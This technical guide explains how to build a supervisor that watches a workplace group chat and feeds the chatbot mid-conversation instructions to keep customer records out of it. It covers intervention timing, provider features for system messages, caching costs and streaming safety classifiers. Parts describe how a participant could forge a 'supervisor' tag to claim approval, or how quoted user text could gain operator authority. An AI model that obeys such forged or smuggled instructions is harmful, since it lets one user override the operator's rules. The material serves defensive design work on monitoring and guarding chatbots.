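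In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (October 2026) took 199 moments when a human project manager had spoken and had Llama 3.1 8B write a facilitator's message for each. The model's messages averaged 38.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the managers, who used proportionally more hedging words. The model could not stay silent, so the study provides no evidence about when to intervene. It does suggest that a bot's intervention may take up more of the chat than a person's unless the builder limits its length.

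### When a bot should speak in a group

A bot can avoid most timing problems by answering only when someone addresses it. Some products also let the bot respond unprompted. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said that the model decides from the conversation when to respond, and that participants can also call on it by name.

Deciding when to step in is hard in a text chat. A voice agent can wait for the end of a turn, but *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a study of agents that play the party game Werewolf, points out that a typed message is complete as soon as someone posts it. A text agent therefore has to decide at every moment whether to contribute.

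*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models time their messages in a group chat. Groups of two to four people chatted about research or planned a trip or event, then wrote factual messages that could have helped them. Each person marked the best place in the transcript for a message and the range of acceptable places. The collection has 384 messages from 35 chats. Fifteen models then read the chats one turn at a time and chose when to post each message.

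The models chose someone's ideal point for 19.0% of the messages and posted 46.4% before anyone would have wanted them. Only 1.0% came after every acceptable range had ended. People from outside the chats did slightly better on the same task, placing 23.7% at an ideal point and 39.7% too early. When the models could read the whole chat before choosing, 92.7% of their placements fell within someone's acceptable range. So the models could recognise a good moment in hindsight but didn't wait for it. They argued that the message was relevant in 92.8% of their justifications and considered waiting in only 0.14%.

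The supervisor's prompt should therefore offer "wait" as a possible verdict and have the supervisor consider what would be lost by waiting. *Beyond What to Say* uses a related approach in which the agent drafts a message and then judges whether to send it. Neither study tests these methods on rule enforcement.

Stepping in early is also less of a fault in moderation. It is distracting when a bot gives a hotel price ten messages too soon, but a warning about customer records fails if it comes even one message late. Silent advice largely avoids the conflict. In message 8, Ben has asked the bot a question, so the bot is due to speak anyway and the supervisor only has to influence what it says. Timing is harder to decide when the supervisor wants the bot to speak without being asked. For Ana and Ben, a sensible rule would be to do this only when real records are already in the chat, and perhaps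 when Ben is about to carry out a plan without consulting the bot.

### Brakes on repeated intervention

Even a correct warning can become a nuisance if the bot repeats it after every message. The supervisor evaluates overlapping windows of messages, so message 8 will appear in several of them and could trigger an alarm each time.

A cooling-off period prevents this. After the bot posts about the customer data rule, the application could block it from posting about that rule again for ten minutes or twenty messages, whichever ends later. The block should apply only to the bot's posts, while the supervisor continues to read and log. The application should also lift the block if the problem becomes more severe, because Ben may paste the rows one minute after a warning about his plan.

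Separate thresholds for opening and closing a concern keep small changes in the score from repeatedly opening and closing it. Suppose the application treats a concern as open whenever the score is above 0.70, and the scores after four messages are 0.72, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.68. The concern opens, closes, reopens and closes again, although hardly anything in the chat has changed. If it instead opens above 0.70 and closes only below 0.30, it opens once and stays open. A concern about an explicit plan like Ben's should stay open until he drops the plan, even if the score falls below 0.30.

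Limiting the number of reminders per person protects participants from constant correction. The application might allow two reminders to Ben about the same rule in a day. When he reaches the limit, the application should refer the case to a human, because otherwise he could keep breaking the rule unsupervised for the rest of the day.

Counting alarms toward a ban, as *VIRENA* allows, is riskier. With the detector from the example above, a colleague who appears in 50 harmless windows a day would trigger one false alarm a day on average. A limit of three alarms would ban this person by about midweek for writing a lot. Only breaches confirmed by a human should count toward a penalty.

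The participants should also have a chance to correct themselves. After message 6, Ana could tell Ben to invent the rows, which would probably embarrass him less coming from her than from a bot. In the meantime, the supervisor can silently advise the bot so it is ready if Ben asks for help. If Ana objects and Ben agrees, the application can close the concern without showing anyone a warning. If she tells him to use whatever is quickest, as she does in message 7, their chance to correct themselves has passed.

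This courtesy has to end when waiting increases the harm, as it does once the rows are in the chat. When there is only a plan, waiting two or three messages may be reasonable if the bot has no reply due. *VIRENA* can delay a moderator's reaction by a set or random number of seconds, so a builder could use it to compare different waits. None of the studies in this section tested cooling-off periods, paired thresholds or limits per person, so the numbers here are only starting points for such trials.

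### How people react to automated interventions

Evidence from Reddit suggests that people don't necessarily resent correction by a machine. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young et al., 2026) examined 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which moderators removed a user's content and gave the user an explanation. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations, and less likely to cut back sharply on posting, when a bot removed their content than when a human moderator did. They were most likely to cut back sharply when the explanation came from an account that represented the whole moderation team.

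The study is observational, and bots may handle more of the minor cases. It also identified bots by words such as "bot" or "auto" in their usernames, which will have misclassified some accounts. "Compliance" means only that an author neither withdrew nor kept breaking the rules, so it doesn't show whether they understood or accepted the correction.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had a less encouraging result: Reddit users who talked privately with a chatbot were not significantly less toxic in the following month than a control group that did not. The experiment invited users whose comments moderators had removed for toxicity, and 893 people took part between August 2023 and April 2024, including the control group. About 21% of the conversations included some hostility, and about 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent. Both figures depended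 heavily on the bot's approach.

Only 12% of those invited responded, and the chatbots ran on models that are now old. Ben's case is also easier because he has no hostile habit to give up. The supervisor only needs to change his next message, and he can easily use an invented row instead. Still, if someone keeps posting customer records, a company shouldn't expect a private talk with a bot to reform them, and a manager should handle it.

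There is also some evidence from live groups. Khan and colleagues summarise an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which groups had no facilitator, a single prompt at the start, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o led people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the group's final decision. So an intervention can affect how people take part without affecting the result that matters, which for Ana and Ben is whether Ben pastes the rows.

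People who run groups already choose between public and private correction according to how well the members know each other. In the interviews for *Creating Group Rules with AI*, administrators of formal WhatsApp groups described public warnings and deletions. Those who ran groups of family or friends avoided confrontation and often messaged the person privately. One gently asked a relative to delete misinformation. Ana and Ben's chat is formal in purpose but has only two people, so a public warning about "a participant" would still identify Ben. A private message is the better first step for his plan if silent advice isn't enough.

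## Writing and placing the injected instruction

Silent advice to the bot is a few sentences long, and its position and wording largely determine whether it works. If it is in the wrong place, the bot may follow Ben's next message instead. If it is vague, the bot may rebuke Ana for something Ben proposed, or refuse to help with the rejected rows at all.

### Where the instruction can go

The application can edit the opening system prompt, attach a tagged note to a participant's message, or add a separate system message partway through the conversation.

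| Place | Authority | Could a participant imitate it? | Effect on the prompt cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening system prompt | The operator's | No | An edit usually makes the stored work on the whole conversation useless |
| Tagged note in a user message | A participant's | Yes, by typing the same tag | None, if the note is in the newest message |
| System message in mid-conversation | The operator's | No, because only the application sets roles | None, if it comes after everything already sent |

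The opening prompt is the right place for rules that the company knows before the chat begins. Adding a verdict on message 8 there works poorly, mainly because changing the opening prompt mid-chat invalidates the cache for everything after the change.

A tagged note works with any chat model. The application adds a line to Ben's message between "supervisor" tags, and the bot will usually follow it. But the note has only the same authority as the rest of his message, so under OpenAI's Model Spec his next message can supersede it. If Ben disagrees with the note and writes "Ana is fine with it, go ahead", the bot has a reason to follow him. He could also type the tag himself and claim that the supervisor has approved the rows. The application can prevent this by removing the tag from everything participants write. It could also put a random code in the tag, but that protects the chat only until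 the bot repeats the code in a reply.

A mid-conversation system message has neither weakness, so it is the best choice where the provider supports it. Providers differ in how long the message lasts and where the application may put it.

### Anthropic's mid-conversation messages

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how an application appends a message with the role "system" to the conversation. The message applies from that point on, and the model should follow it if it conflicts with what a user writes or with the opening system prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 is the oldest model that accepts these messages. Most later models do too, but Claude Sonnet 5 isn't listed among them.

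The injected instruction has to come directly after a user's turn, and only a reply from the model may follow it. (Tools that run on Anthropic's servers are an exception.) This rule matters mainly in group chats. Suppose the verdict on message 6 arrives before Ana writes message 7. The application can't leave the instruction between the two messages, because the interface would return an error on the next request. It has to store the instruction and add it after message 8, when it calls the bot. The wait also lets the application drop the instruction if Ana has talked Ben out of his plan in the meantime.

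By default, the message stays in force for the rest of the conversation. In a beta version, the application can limit it to the current turn. Once a later user message follows, the model stops receiving the text and it costs nothing, but the application must keep sending the old message unchanged as part of the history.

With this option, a handbook search run by the application clears the instruction, because Anthropic's interface treats the search result as a user message. If the bot looks up the date format before answering message 8, it will write message 9 without the supervisor's advice. The application therefore has to add the instruction again after each search result.

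Even this may fail on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic trained them to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they can mistake a system message directly after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it. With these two models, it is probably safer to place a lasting message right after Ben's question, before the search begins. A builder should test this with the bot's own tools.

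The same kind of message can remove a tool from the bot, though this feature is also in beta. If Ana and Ben's bot could open attached files, the application could remove that tool while Ben's plan was open and restore it afterwards. This is more reliable than advising the bot not to open the error file. Tool changes can't go in a message limited to one turn, so the application has to reverse them itself.

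### Equivalents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes two ways to give a model instructions that take priority over the user's input. A developer message stays in the conversation, while the "instructions" setting applies only to the response the application is requesting.

The position of those instructions depends on the model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI places them after the conversation, so the application can change them for each reply without losing the cached history. For earlier models, one reply in the OpenAI forum thread *About System Message on Response API* described the text as "forced into the start of the context", where any change affects everything after it. A builder who moves an existing bot to a newer model should check the placement again.

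Google's *Interactions API* also applies its "system_instruction" setting to one reply at a time, even when Google stores the conversation. The application could add the supervisor's advice for message 9 and leave it out afterwards. But it must resend the bot's standing rules each time, or the bot will answer without them.

Google has a separate interface for live sessions, and sources disagree on whether its system instructions can be updated during a session. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* lists this as a supported feature. Firebase's *Administra sesiones para la API de Live*, from Google's platform for app developers, gives code that does it by sending text with the role "system", although not yet for web apps. The new instruction holds for the rest of the session. But in *Unable to update gemini live session configuration without closing the existing session*, an undated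 thread on Google's forum, one reply stated that an active session could not be updated at all, and other users pointed out the contradiction. The reply may be out of date, and a short trial would show whether the update works in a given setup.

### What an edit does to the prompt cache

A provider can reuse its stored work only if the new request begins exactly as an earlier one did. Anthropic orders a request with the tool definitions first, then the opening system prompt, then the messages. Adding one sentence to the opening prompt changes the text that comes before every message, so the provider has to process the whole conversation again.

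Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices. Writing a token to the default cache costs 1.25 times as much as an ordinary input token, and reading a stored token costs 0.1 times as much on most models. Suppose Ana and Ben's bot has a context of 20,000 tokens, all of it in the cache, and the supervisor's instruction is 100 tokens long. In units of one ordinary input token, the costs are:

- editing the opening prompt: 20,000 × 1.25 = 25,000, plus 125 for the instruction
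- appending a system message: 20,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1.25 = 2,125

Appending is about twelve times cheaper, and some newer models have even lower prices for reading the cache:

| Model | Cost of reading a token | Editing the opening prompt | Appending 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models | 0.1 | about 25,000 | 2,125 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | about 25,000 | 1,125 |
| Claude Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | 0.025 | about 25,000 | 625 |

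On Claude Opus 5.5, where a million input tokens cost $4, editing the opening prompt costs 10 cents and appending a message costs less than half a cent. The difference is negligible for one pair of colleagues, but a company whose supervisors inject 10,000 instructions a day would pay $1,000 a day for edits or $45 for appended messages. Removing the instruction from the opening prompt later changes the beginning again and adds about 25,000 units.

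OpenAI's prices lead to nearly the same result. On GPT-6.2 Sol, reading costs 0.05, and OpenAI charges the ordinary rate for instructions placed after the conversation. Adding the same 100 tokens would bring the total to 1,100 units, and the application would pay for them again with every reply that needs them.

All of this assumes the provider still has the stored work. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes. Under that default, if the bot last replied ten minutes ago, the provider has to process the full context wherever the instruction goes. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary rate. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models, which suits a slow office chat better.

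### What the instruction should contain

For message 8, the forum builder's planned wording could become:

> Your user said he will share customer data. They should not share customer data. Reply accordingly.

The bot might reply, "I can't discuss customer data in this chat. Please remember to follow company policy." Ana might think the bot means her. Ben, who believed he was being careful, doesn't learn why his plan is unsafe. The import is still broken, so he may paste the rows for Ana to look at instead.

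A better instruction covers five points. The right-hand column gives the likely fault if the supervisor leaves one out.

| Part | Text for message 8 | Likely fault without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact observed | Ben has offered to paste rows from the error file with the card numbers removed. He has not posted any customer data. | The bot treats a plan as a breach |
| Person concerned | The offer came from Ben, not Ana. | The bot corrects Ana, or both of them |
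| Action wanted | Ask Ben for one invented row with the same date format. Explain that names and email addresses identify customers even without card numbers. Use two sentences at most. | The bot refuses and drops the original problem |
| What not to reveal | Do not quote this note or accuse Ben of breaking a rule. If someone asks whether you receive instructions, say that you do. | The bot announces the verdict to the group |
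| When it lapses | This applies until Ben agrees to use invented data. | The bot keeps returning to the subject |

With this instruction, the bot might reply, "Please don't paste the real rows, because names and email addresses identify customers even without the card numbers. Could you make up one row with a date in the same format as the rejected ones?" Ben can do that in a minute. Both replies are invented examples.

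The good instruction starts with the facts because Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come in a system message. Anthropic therefore recommends presenting a system message as information. "Ignore what Ben said" is likely to work less well than a description of his offer and the problem with it. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit instructions, at least for its GPT models, which it says do best when the prompt contains the precise logic and data for the task. The supervisor can follow both recommendations by stating the facts and then proposing something that helps Ben. Neither company gives measurements to support its advice.

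The instruction should also make sense to a model that sees only the bot's context. It shouldn't mention "message 8" if the messages are numbered only in the application's records, or "severity 1" if the bot doesn't have the table of rules. Names should match the labels in front of the messages, and if the chat has two Bens, the labels must distinguish them.

The supervisor could write each instruction itself instead of using a template, which would let it respond to unusual situations. But it might copy Ben's message into the instruction, and anything in a system message gains the operator's authority. Anthropic warns against placing web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool output there for this reason. The same caution makes sense for participants' words, since one participant should not gain authority over another by being quoted. If Ben's message includes "the data team has approved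 this", quoting it carelessly could present his claim as the operator's. Copying message 10 would also put the customers' details in the context a second time.

A template for each rule and severity level avoids most of these problems. The supervisor returns the rule, the participant's ID and the type of plan, and the application inserts them into sentences the company has tested. If no template covers a case, the supervisor can write a short description in its own words, and the application can check the description for email addresses and long quotations before adding it. Templates are less flexible, but there are few sensible ways to ask a colleague for an invented row.

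### Instructions for one reply and lasting instructions

*SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for simulating and testing conversations, has a component much like the supervisor. Its "orchestrators" monitor a dialogue and inject instructions into an agent when a condition holds. An instruction can apply once or persist over many turns. A simple orchestrator might look for the word "confused" and instruct the agent to be brief and add an example. Another keeps a conversation between a minimum and a maximum number of turns. Developers can attach several orchestrators to the same agent.

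SDialog's documentation includes a more advanced example in which a language model reads everything the other speaker has said so far. It answers two questions, whether the speaker has shown professional expertise and whether they have mentioned something sad or worth celebrating. The first "yes" to each question adds a lasting instruction. The code then stops asking that question, which saves model calls. (The documentation says that it asks each question only once, but the code repeats the question until the answer is "yes".)

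The example also shows how a lasting instruction becomes stale. The instruction for emotional news tells the bot to acknowledge the news explicitly, which is kind in one reply. But the instruction never expires, so a bot that followed it literally would repeat the acknowledgement in every later reply, even when answering an unrelated question about date formats. Burdisso and colleagues' instructions would work better if the acknowledgement applied once and only the change of tone persisted. Their evaluation compared models of different sizes without orchestrators, so it is not evidence that agents follow the injected text.

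Ana and Ben's chat needs both kinds:

| Instruction | Duration | Reason to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer message 8 by asking for an invented row | One reply | The bot has replied |
| Do not accept real rows from the error file | Lasting | Ben agrees to invent a row |
| Do not repeat the details in message 10 | Lasting | Ben has deleted the message and the application has removed its text from the context |
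| Ask Ben to delete message 10 | One reply, repeated at most once | The rows are gone, or a human has taken over |

An event is usually a better end point for an instruction than a time limit. Ben may go to lunch after message 9 and return with the error file still open, so an instruction that expired after 30 minutes would be missing when he needed it. A long time limit is still useful as a backup. For example, the supervisor could reread the chat after a week and decide whether the instruction still applies.

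The application should do most of this tracking. If the instruction says "until Ben agrees to use invented data", the bot can judge for itself whether he has agreed, but it may mistake a polite "good point" for agreement. The supervisor is already watching for his agreement and can report when the concern is resolved.

**Ending a lasting instruction.** Anthropic recommends appending a new system message, which takes precedence over the earlier one. The supervisor could write, "Ben has agreed to invent a row. The earlier note about his offer no longer applies." Anthropic advises against deleting the old text because this invalidates the cache from that point onward and, on its newest models, the reasoning stored with every later reply. However, if message 10 itself contains real customer data, the application should remove its text, even though this makes the next reply slower and more expensive.

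Amendments can become confusing in a long chat. If the supervisor appends an instruction about Ben, one about Ana and then a message cancelling "the earlier note", the bot has to work out which note that is. It may also treat the newer instruction about Ana as replacing the one about Ben.

A single list of current instructions avoids this. Before each reply, the application uses its stored records to write one short message containing only the instructions still in force. With Anthropic, the application can send the list as a message for the current turn. OpenAI's "instructions" setting and Google's "system_instruction" serve the same purpose, provided the application includes the bot's standing rules where necessary. An instruction then ends when the application leaves it off the list, with no need to cancel it. The bot will still see from its own message 9 that it asked for an invented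 row. The provider has to process the list as new text each time, but this costs little for a list of a few hundred tokens.

Anthropic describes another pattern for long-lasting permissions: a full instruction at the start, a short reminder every several turns, and a notice when the permission ends. A supervisor could use it to ban real rows for the whole migration. The reminders would keep the ban near the newest messages, at the end of the context.

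### How reliably bots follow instructions

The providers' guides rank system messages above user messages but don't give rates for how often models fail to follow that ranking. An instruction at the start of a chat may also become less effective as the chat gets longer. In *Following Instructions Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that GPT-4.1 sometimes completely ignored the "instructions" text once a conversation reached about 40 messages. This is one person's experience with an old model.

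Yang and colleagues' confidentiality test is better evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 guarded the data less well by the tenth round of that test. But the models received their rules before the conversation began, so the test doesn't show how much a new instruction in the ninth round would have helped.

*How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, from Amazon's agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, compares instructions given at the right moment with instructions given in advance. The test used a chatbot that renews library books. The chatbot had to check that a book had not been recalled, use the borrower's real card number, limit renewals to 30 days, send a confirmation and stay cheerful. The developer built five versions and ran each 600 times, 100 times in each of six scenarios.

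| Version | Runs passed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 15.7% | 1,870 |
| Short rules in the prompt | 82.5% | 2,329 |
| Detailed written procedure in the prompt | 99.8% | 9,879 |
| Fixed workflow of several agents | 80.8% | 3,116 |
| Timely instructions ("steering") | 100% | 3,346 |

In the steering version, small programs checked what the bot was about to do. If it tried to renew a book without checking the status, one program cancelled the attempt and told the bot to check first and then retry. Another used a language model to judge the tone of each reply, and could discard the reply and have the bot write a new one. Strands Agents' *Steering* describes a third option, in which the agent waits for a human before using a tool.

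The result is encouraging for rules that are easy to check, but the 17.5-point advantage over short rules is weak evidence of how well timely wording works by itself, because the steering version could also block a wrong action. A bot that ignored the advice to check the book's status would still have been unable to renew it. A separate policy engine enforced the 30-day limit. In the terms used for Ana and Ben's chat, the steering version was a gate with a chance to retry, while a supervisor in a parallel layout cannot block actions.

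Steering and the detailed procedure are also much closer than they appear from the headline result. The detailed procedure failed only once in 600 runs. It used about three times as many input tokens as steering, but fixed text at the start of a prompt can be cached, so the difference in price could be much smaller. The fixed workflow did badly mostly because of one scenario, a simple question about which books the user had borrowed. It passed 2% of those runs and 96.6% of the rest.

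Most failures with short rules were forgotten steps. In 43% of the failed runs, the bot skipped the status check, and in 40% it forgot the confirmation. It rarely gave in to the user. When users were deliberately difficult, it accepted a false card number 6% of the time and adopted a rude tone 3% of the time. Ben is asking the bot to accept something it shouldn't, so his case is closer to giving in than to forgetting a step, and the test has few such failures to learn from.

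Strands Agents was testing its own product and does not name the model. Even with no failures in 600 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and it could be higher in situations unlike the six scenarios. The bot dealt with one user at a time and mostly used tools. The runs did not test whether a bot in a group would correct the right person, keep quiet about the verdict or drop an instruction when it lapsed.

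The retry is still worth using in the few moments when Ana and Ben's supervisor holds the bot's replies. If the draft of message 9 accepts the real rows despite the instruction, the application can discard it and request another, stating the problem more specifically, for example "the draft accepts real rows, but an invented row is enough". It should allow only one or two attempts. If the last draft still accepts the rows, the application can post a fixed sentence asking Ben for an invented row, which doesn't depend on the bot's output.

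## Working out the delay and the cost

A supervisor's instruction changes nothing until the bot writes a reply with it in context. The delay that matters therefore runs from the breach to that reply, and it has four parts:

1. the wait until the next evaluation starts
2. the evaluation
3. the update of the bot's context
4. the wait until the bot next replies

The update normally takes milliseconds, so the example below leaves it out. The other parts of the delay depend as much on when people post as on how fast the model runs.

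### A worked example

Suppose the supervisor works in the parallel layout, where the bot doesn't wait for the supervisor. Participants post a message every 5 seconds, the supervisor evaluates after every third message, each evaluation takes 2 seconds, and the bot replies every 20 seconds. A breach is equally likely to be any of the three messages between evaluations.

| Position of the breach | Wait for the evaluation | Instruction ready after | Chance that a bot reply starts first |
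|---|---|---|---|
| First of three | 10 s | 12 s | 60% |
| Second of three | 5 s | 7 s | 35% |
| Third of three | 0 s | 2 s | 10% |
| Mean | 5 s | 7 s | 35% |

The last column is the time in the third column divided by 20, because the bot's next reply is equally likely to start at any moment in the 20 seconds after the breach. Once the instruction is ready, the bot's next reply starts 10 seconds later on average. The mean delay is 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 seconds, during which participants post three or four more messages. The longest possible delay is 32 seconds.

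If the supervisor evaluates every message, the instruction is always ready after 2 seconds. The bot then starts its next reply without the instruction after only 10% of breaches, but the mean delay falls only to 12 seconds, because most of it is time when the bot is silent. Even an instant classifier would leave a mean delay of 10 seconds. To get below 10 seconds, the application has to make the bot speak, as it should after Ben pastes the rows in message 10.

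The example assumes that spacing is regular and that the bot's timing is unrelated to the breach. If the bot replied at random moments, still 20 seconds apart on average, the mean wait for a reply would be 20 seconds instead of 10, because a breach is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With an evaluation after every third message, the mean delay would rise to 27 seconds. The share of breaches followed by an uninstructed reply would fall from 35% to 28%.

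The timing assumption fails completely when a breach is addressed to the bot, as in message 8, where Ben asks it a question. The bot starts answering at once, so a verdict on message 8 always comes too late to affect how that answer begins. The bot's next reply may come 20 seconds later, after Ben has pasted the rows.

An earlier verdict avoids this. At one message every 5 seconds, Ben posts message 8 ten seconds after message 6, so a 2-second verdict on message 6 arrives 8 seconds before he posts. The application can also discard an unfinished draft. If the bot takes 3 seconds to write message 9 and the application posts only complete replies, a 2-second verdict arrives one second before the reply would appear. This works only if the evaluation starts immediately, so the application should run one whenever someone addresses the bot, even if it otherwise evaluates only every third message.

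Discarding drafts also helps in the original example. With 3-second drafts, the share of breaches followed by an uninstructed reply falls from 35% to about 22% if the supervisor evaluates every third message, and from 10% to zero if it evaluates every message.

### Busy rooms and bursts

LiveKit's observer runs one evaluation at a time and, when it finishes, starts another if anything new has arrived. In a busy room, a message posted just after an evaluation starts must wait for that evaluation and then its own, which takes up to 4 seconds here. The average wait across all messages is about 3 seconds.

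The delay doesn't grow any further, because each evaluation covers everything that has arrived since the last one. If the supervisor instead worked through a queue one message at a time, with one message arriving each second and 2 seconds per evaluation, 30 messages would be waiting after a minute, and it would need another minute to reach the newest. LiveKit's loop also limits the cost, because it can't make more than 30 calls a minute however busy the room is.

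Its weak point is the fixed window of ten messages, which can miss some of what arrives during a slow evaluation. At 2 seconds per evaluation, this happens only if people post more than five messages a second. If the provider is overloaded and an evaluation takes 20 seconds, it happens even at one message a second.

People also tend to post in bursts. Suppose six messages arrive 0.6 seconds apart and then nobody writes for 27 seconds. This is still an average of one message every 5 seconds. With an evaluation for every message, LiveKit's loop would handle the burst in three calls:

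| Message | Posted at | Verdict at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 2 | 0.6 s | 4.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 1.2 s | 4.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 4 | 1.8 s | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 | 2.4 s | 6.0 s | 3.6 s |
| 6 | 3.0 s | 6.0 s | 3.0 s |

When messages come in a burst instead of at regular intervals, the mean delay rises only from 2 seconds to 2.8, but the delay counted in messages grows more. When the verdict on message 1 arrives, three more messages are already on the screen, compared with none when messages are evenly spaced.

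Evaluating every third message has a worse problem with bursts. If Ben pastes the rows in the fourth message of a burst and everyone then goes to lunch, the supervisor won't read them until two more messages arrive. The application therefore needs a timer as well as a counter. For example, it could run an evaluation after three messages or 5 seconds after the oldest unread one, whichever comes first. LiveKit also suggests counting tokens instead of messages. That would suit message 10, because a large paste could trigger an evaluation by itself, while a few short answers would not.

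One reply in *Is a parallel Observer Layer overkill for real-time guardrails* recommended pausing for two or three seconds before an evaluation, both to reduce the cost of calls and to avoid evaluating a context that is already out of date. In the burst above, a pause of 2.5 seconds after the last message would cut three calls to one, and the verdict would arrive at 7.5 seconds. With messages every 5 seconds, though, the pause would save no calls, and the share of breaches followed by an uninstructed reply would rise from 10% to 22.5%. If each new message restarts the pause, a room that never goes quiet is never evaluated, so the total wait also needs an upper limit.

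### The delay from a gate

In the example, the bot replies 180 times an hour, so a 2-second gate would add 6 minutes of waiting in that hour.

Suppose the chat has one breach an hour. A supervisor that evaluates every message in parallel would let through one uninstructed reply every ten hours. A gate would prevent these replies, but it would add 1,800 waits for each one it prevented, which few teams would accept for minor breaches. If the breaches are mostly requests to the bot, like Ben's in message 8, a parallel supervisor without draft discarding lets through about one bad reply an hour, and the gate looks much more worthwhile.

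A builder can make the gate faster by using a cascade. If a small model checks every reply in 0.3 seconds and sends 2% of them to a large model that takes 2 seconds, the average wait is 0.34 seconds. A breach that the large model catches takes 2.3 seconds, however, because it goes through both checks. The application can also let the bot draft its reply during the evaluation and hold only the finished text. A 2-second evaluation then adds no delay to a 3-second draft. If the supervisor objects, the bot starts again after 2 seconds and the reply takes 5 seconds instead of 3.

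### Classifiers that score text as the bot writes it

A supervisor that reviews drafts can start before the chat bot finishes its reply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming version of Alibaba's safety classifier that scores each token as the chat model produces it. It raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which prevents some false alarms. On average, it was about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete text.

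To measure the classifier's speed, people marked the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial. Its first alarm fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. It did less well on text that included the model's reasoning, raising the alarm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

An ordinary classifier can imitate a streaming one by rereading the reply every few words. But if it rereads everything after each 32 tokens, it processes 1,760 tokens for a 320-token reply, or 5.5 times the reply's length. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the streaming classifier's processing time grew almost in proportion to the reply's length, while the rereading classifier's grew much faster.

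They also combined the classifier with a method that deletes unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. According to one judging model, this raised the share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average wait was 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The test prompts appear to have been mostly harmful, so the average wait in an office chat should be far shorter.

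Checking whole sentences is a compromise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, hold back each sentence while their classifier reads it and the chat model writes the next one. One check takes 36 milliseconds. They estimated the added delay by replaying replies of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces:

| When the check runs | Added delay per reply | When a problem can be caught |
|---|---|---|
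| Once, after the whole reply | 36 ms | At the end |
| After each piece, while the model pauses | 576 ms | After each piece |
| After each piece, while the model writes on | 36 ms | After each piece |

The last figure holds for models that write 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finishes a piece before the classifier has checked the previous one, and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

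Across five test sets, the classifier caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. At 180 replies an hour, that would mean about 13 needless interventions, so the builder would need a second check before discarding a draft.

The newest designs check the reply without a separate model. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, uses the chat model's own intermediate calculations. It added 0.8 to 2.3% to the total response time of a model with 122 billion parameters, and it can give a verdict on the user's message before the reply starts, so it can act as a gate with almost no wait. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports a larger overhead of about 12%. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, and a 512-token reply took 10.8 seconds instead of 9.6. The two figures come from different setups, so they don't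 show which classifier is more efficient.

These classifiers are attractive for Ana and Ben's bot because the chat model has already processed the whole conversation when it writes message 9. A classifier that uses the model's calculations could in principle detect that "a few rows would be enough" accepts real records. But *PGuard* was trained on 29 general categories of harm, so the company would probably have to train it on examples of its own rule. The company would also have to run the chat model itself, because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers access to these calculations.

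Streaming does little to reduce the delay in checking participants' messages. Ben's messages arrive complete, and a small classifier can process one in a few hundredths of a second anyway.

### Voice

People on a call usually reply within a fraction of a second. If a voice bot waits 2 seconds for an evaluation, the participants hear a long silence, though the same delay would go unnoticed in a text chat. If the bot doesn't wait, it will often have started its answer before the verdict arrives, and some participants will have heard the beginning.

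*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to cover such a wait. A fast model listens and speaks in steps of 80 milliseconds, while a slow model answers hard questions in the background. When it calls the slow model, the fast model says a short filler sentence and carries on with the conversation. The system then feeds the slow model's answer into the fast model's context, up to 100 tokens per step.

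One call to the slow model, GPT-5.2, took about 2 seconds, and this section assumes that evaluation time throughout. A task that needs three calls would take about 6 seconds. The researchers ran the slow model in the tests but set the delays themselves, at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per call.

A longer delay barely reduced the fast model's accuracy. On a set of trivia questions, it was 80.3% when the answer came after 1.5 seconds and 79.9% when it came after 2.5 seconds. The accuracy of MoshiRAG, an earlier system of the same kind, fell from 85.4% to 63.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the way their system inserts the text. This suggests that a voice bot can use information that arrives while it is speaking, and use it well, if its developers have trained it to.

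Here the fast model decides when to call the slow one, which is the reverse of how a supervisor works. Ben's offer would be dangerous because the bot wouldn't detect a problem and so wouldn't ask for help. The application could still use the same filler. If a keyword check detects an offer to read out customer records, the bot can say "let me check whether I can take those", which lasts about 2 seconds, while the supervisor evaluates the offer. Only suspicious turns would then be delayed.

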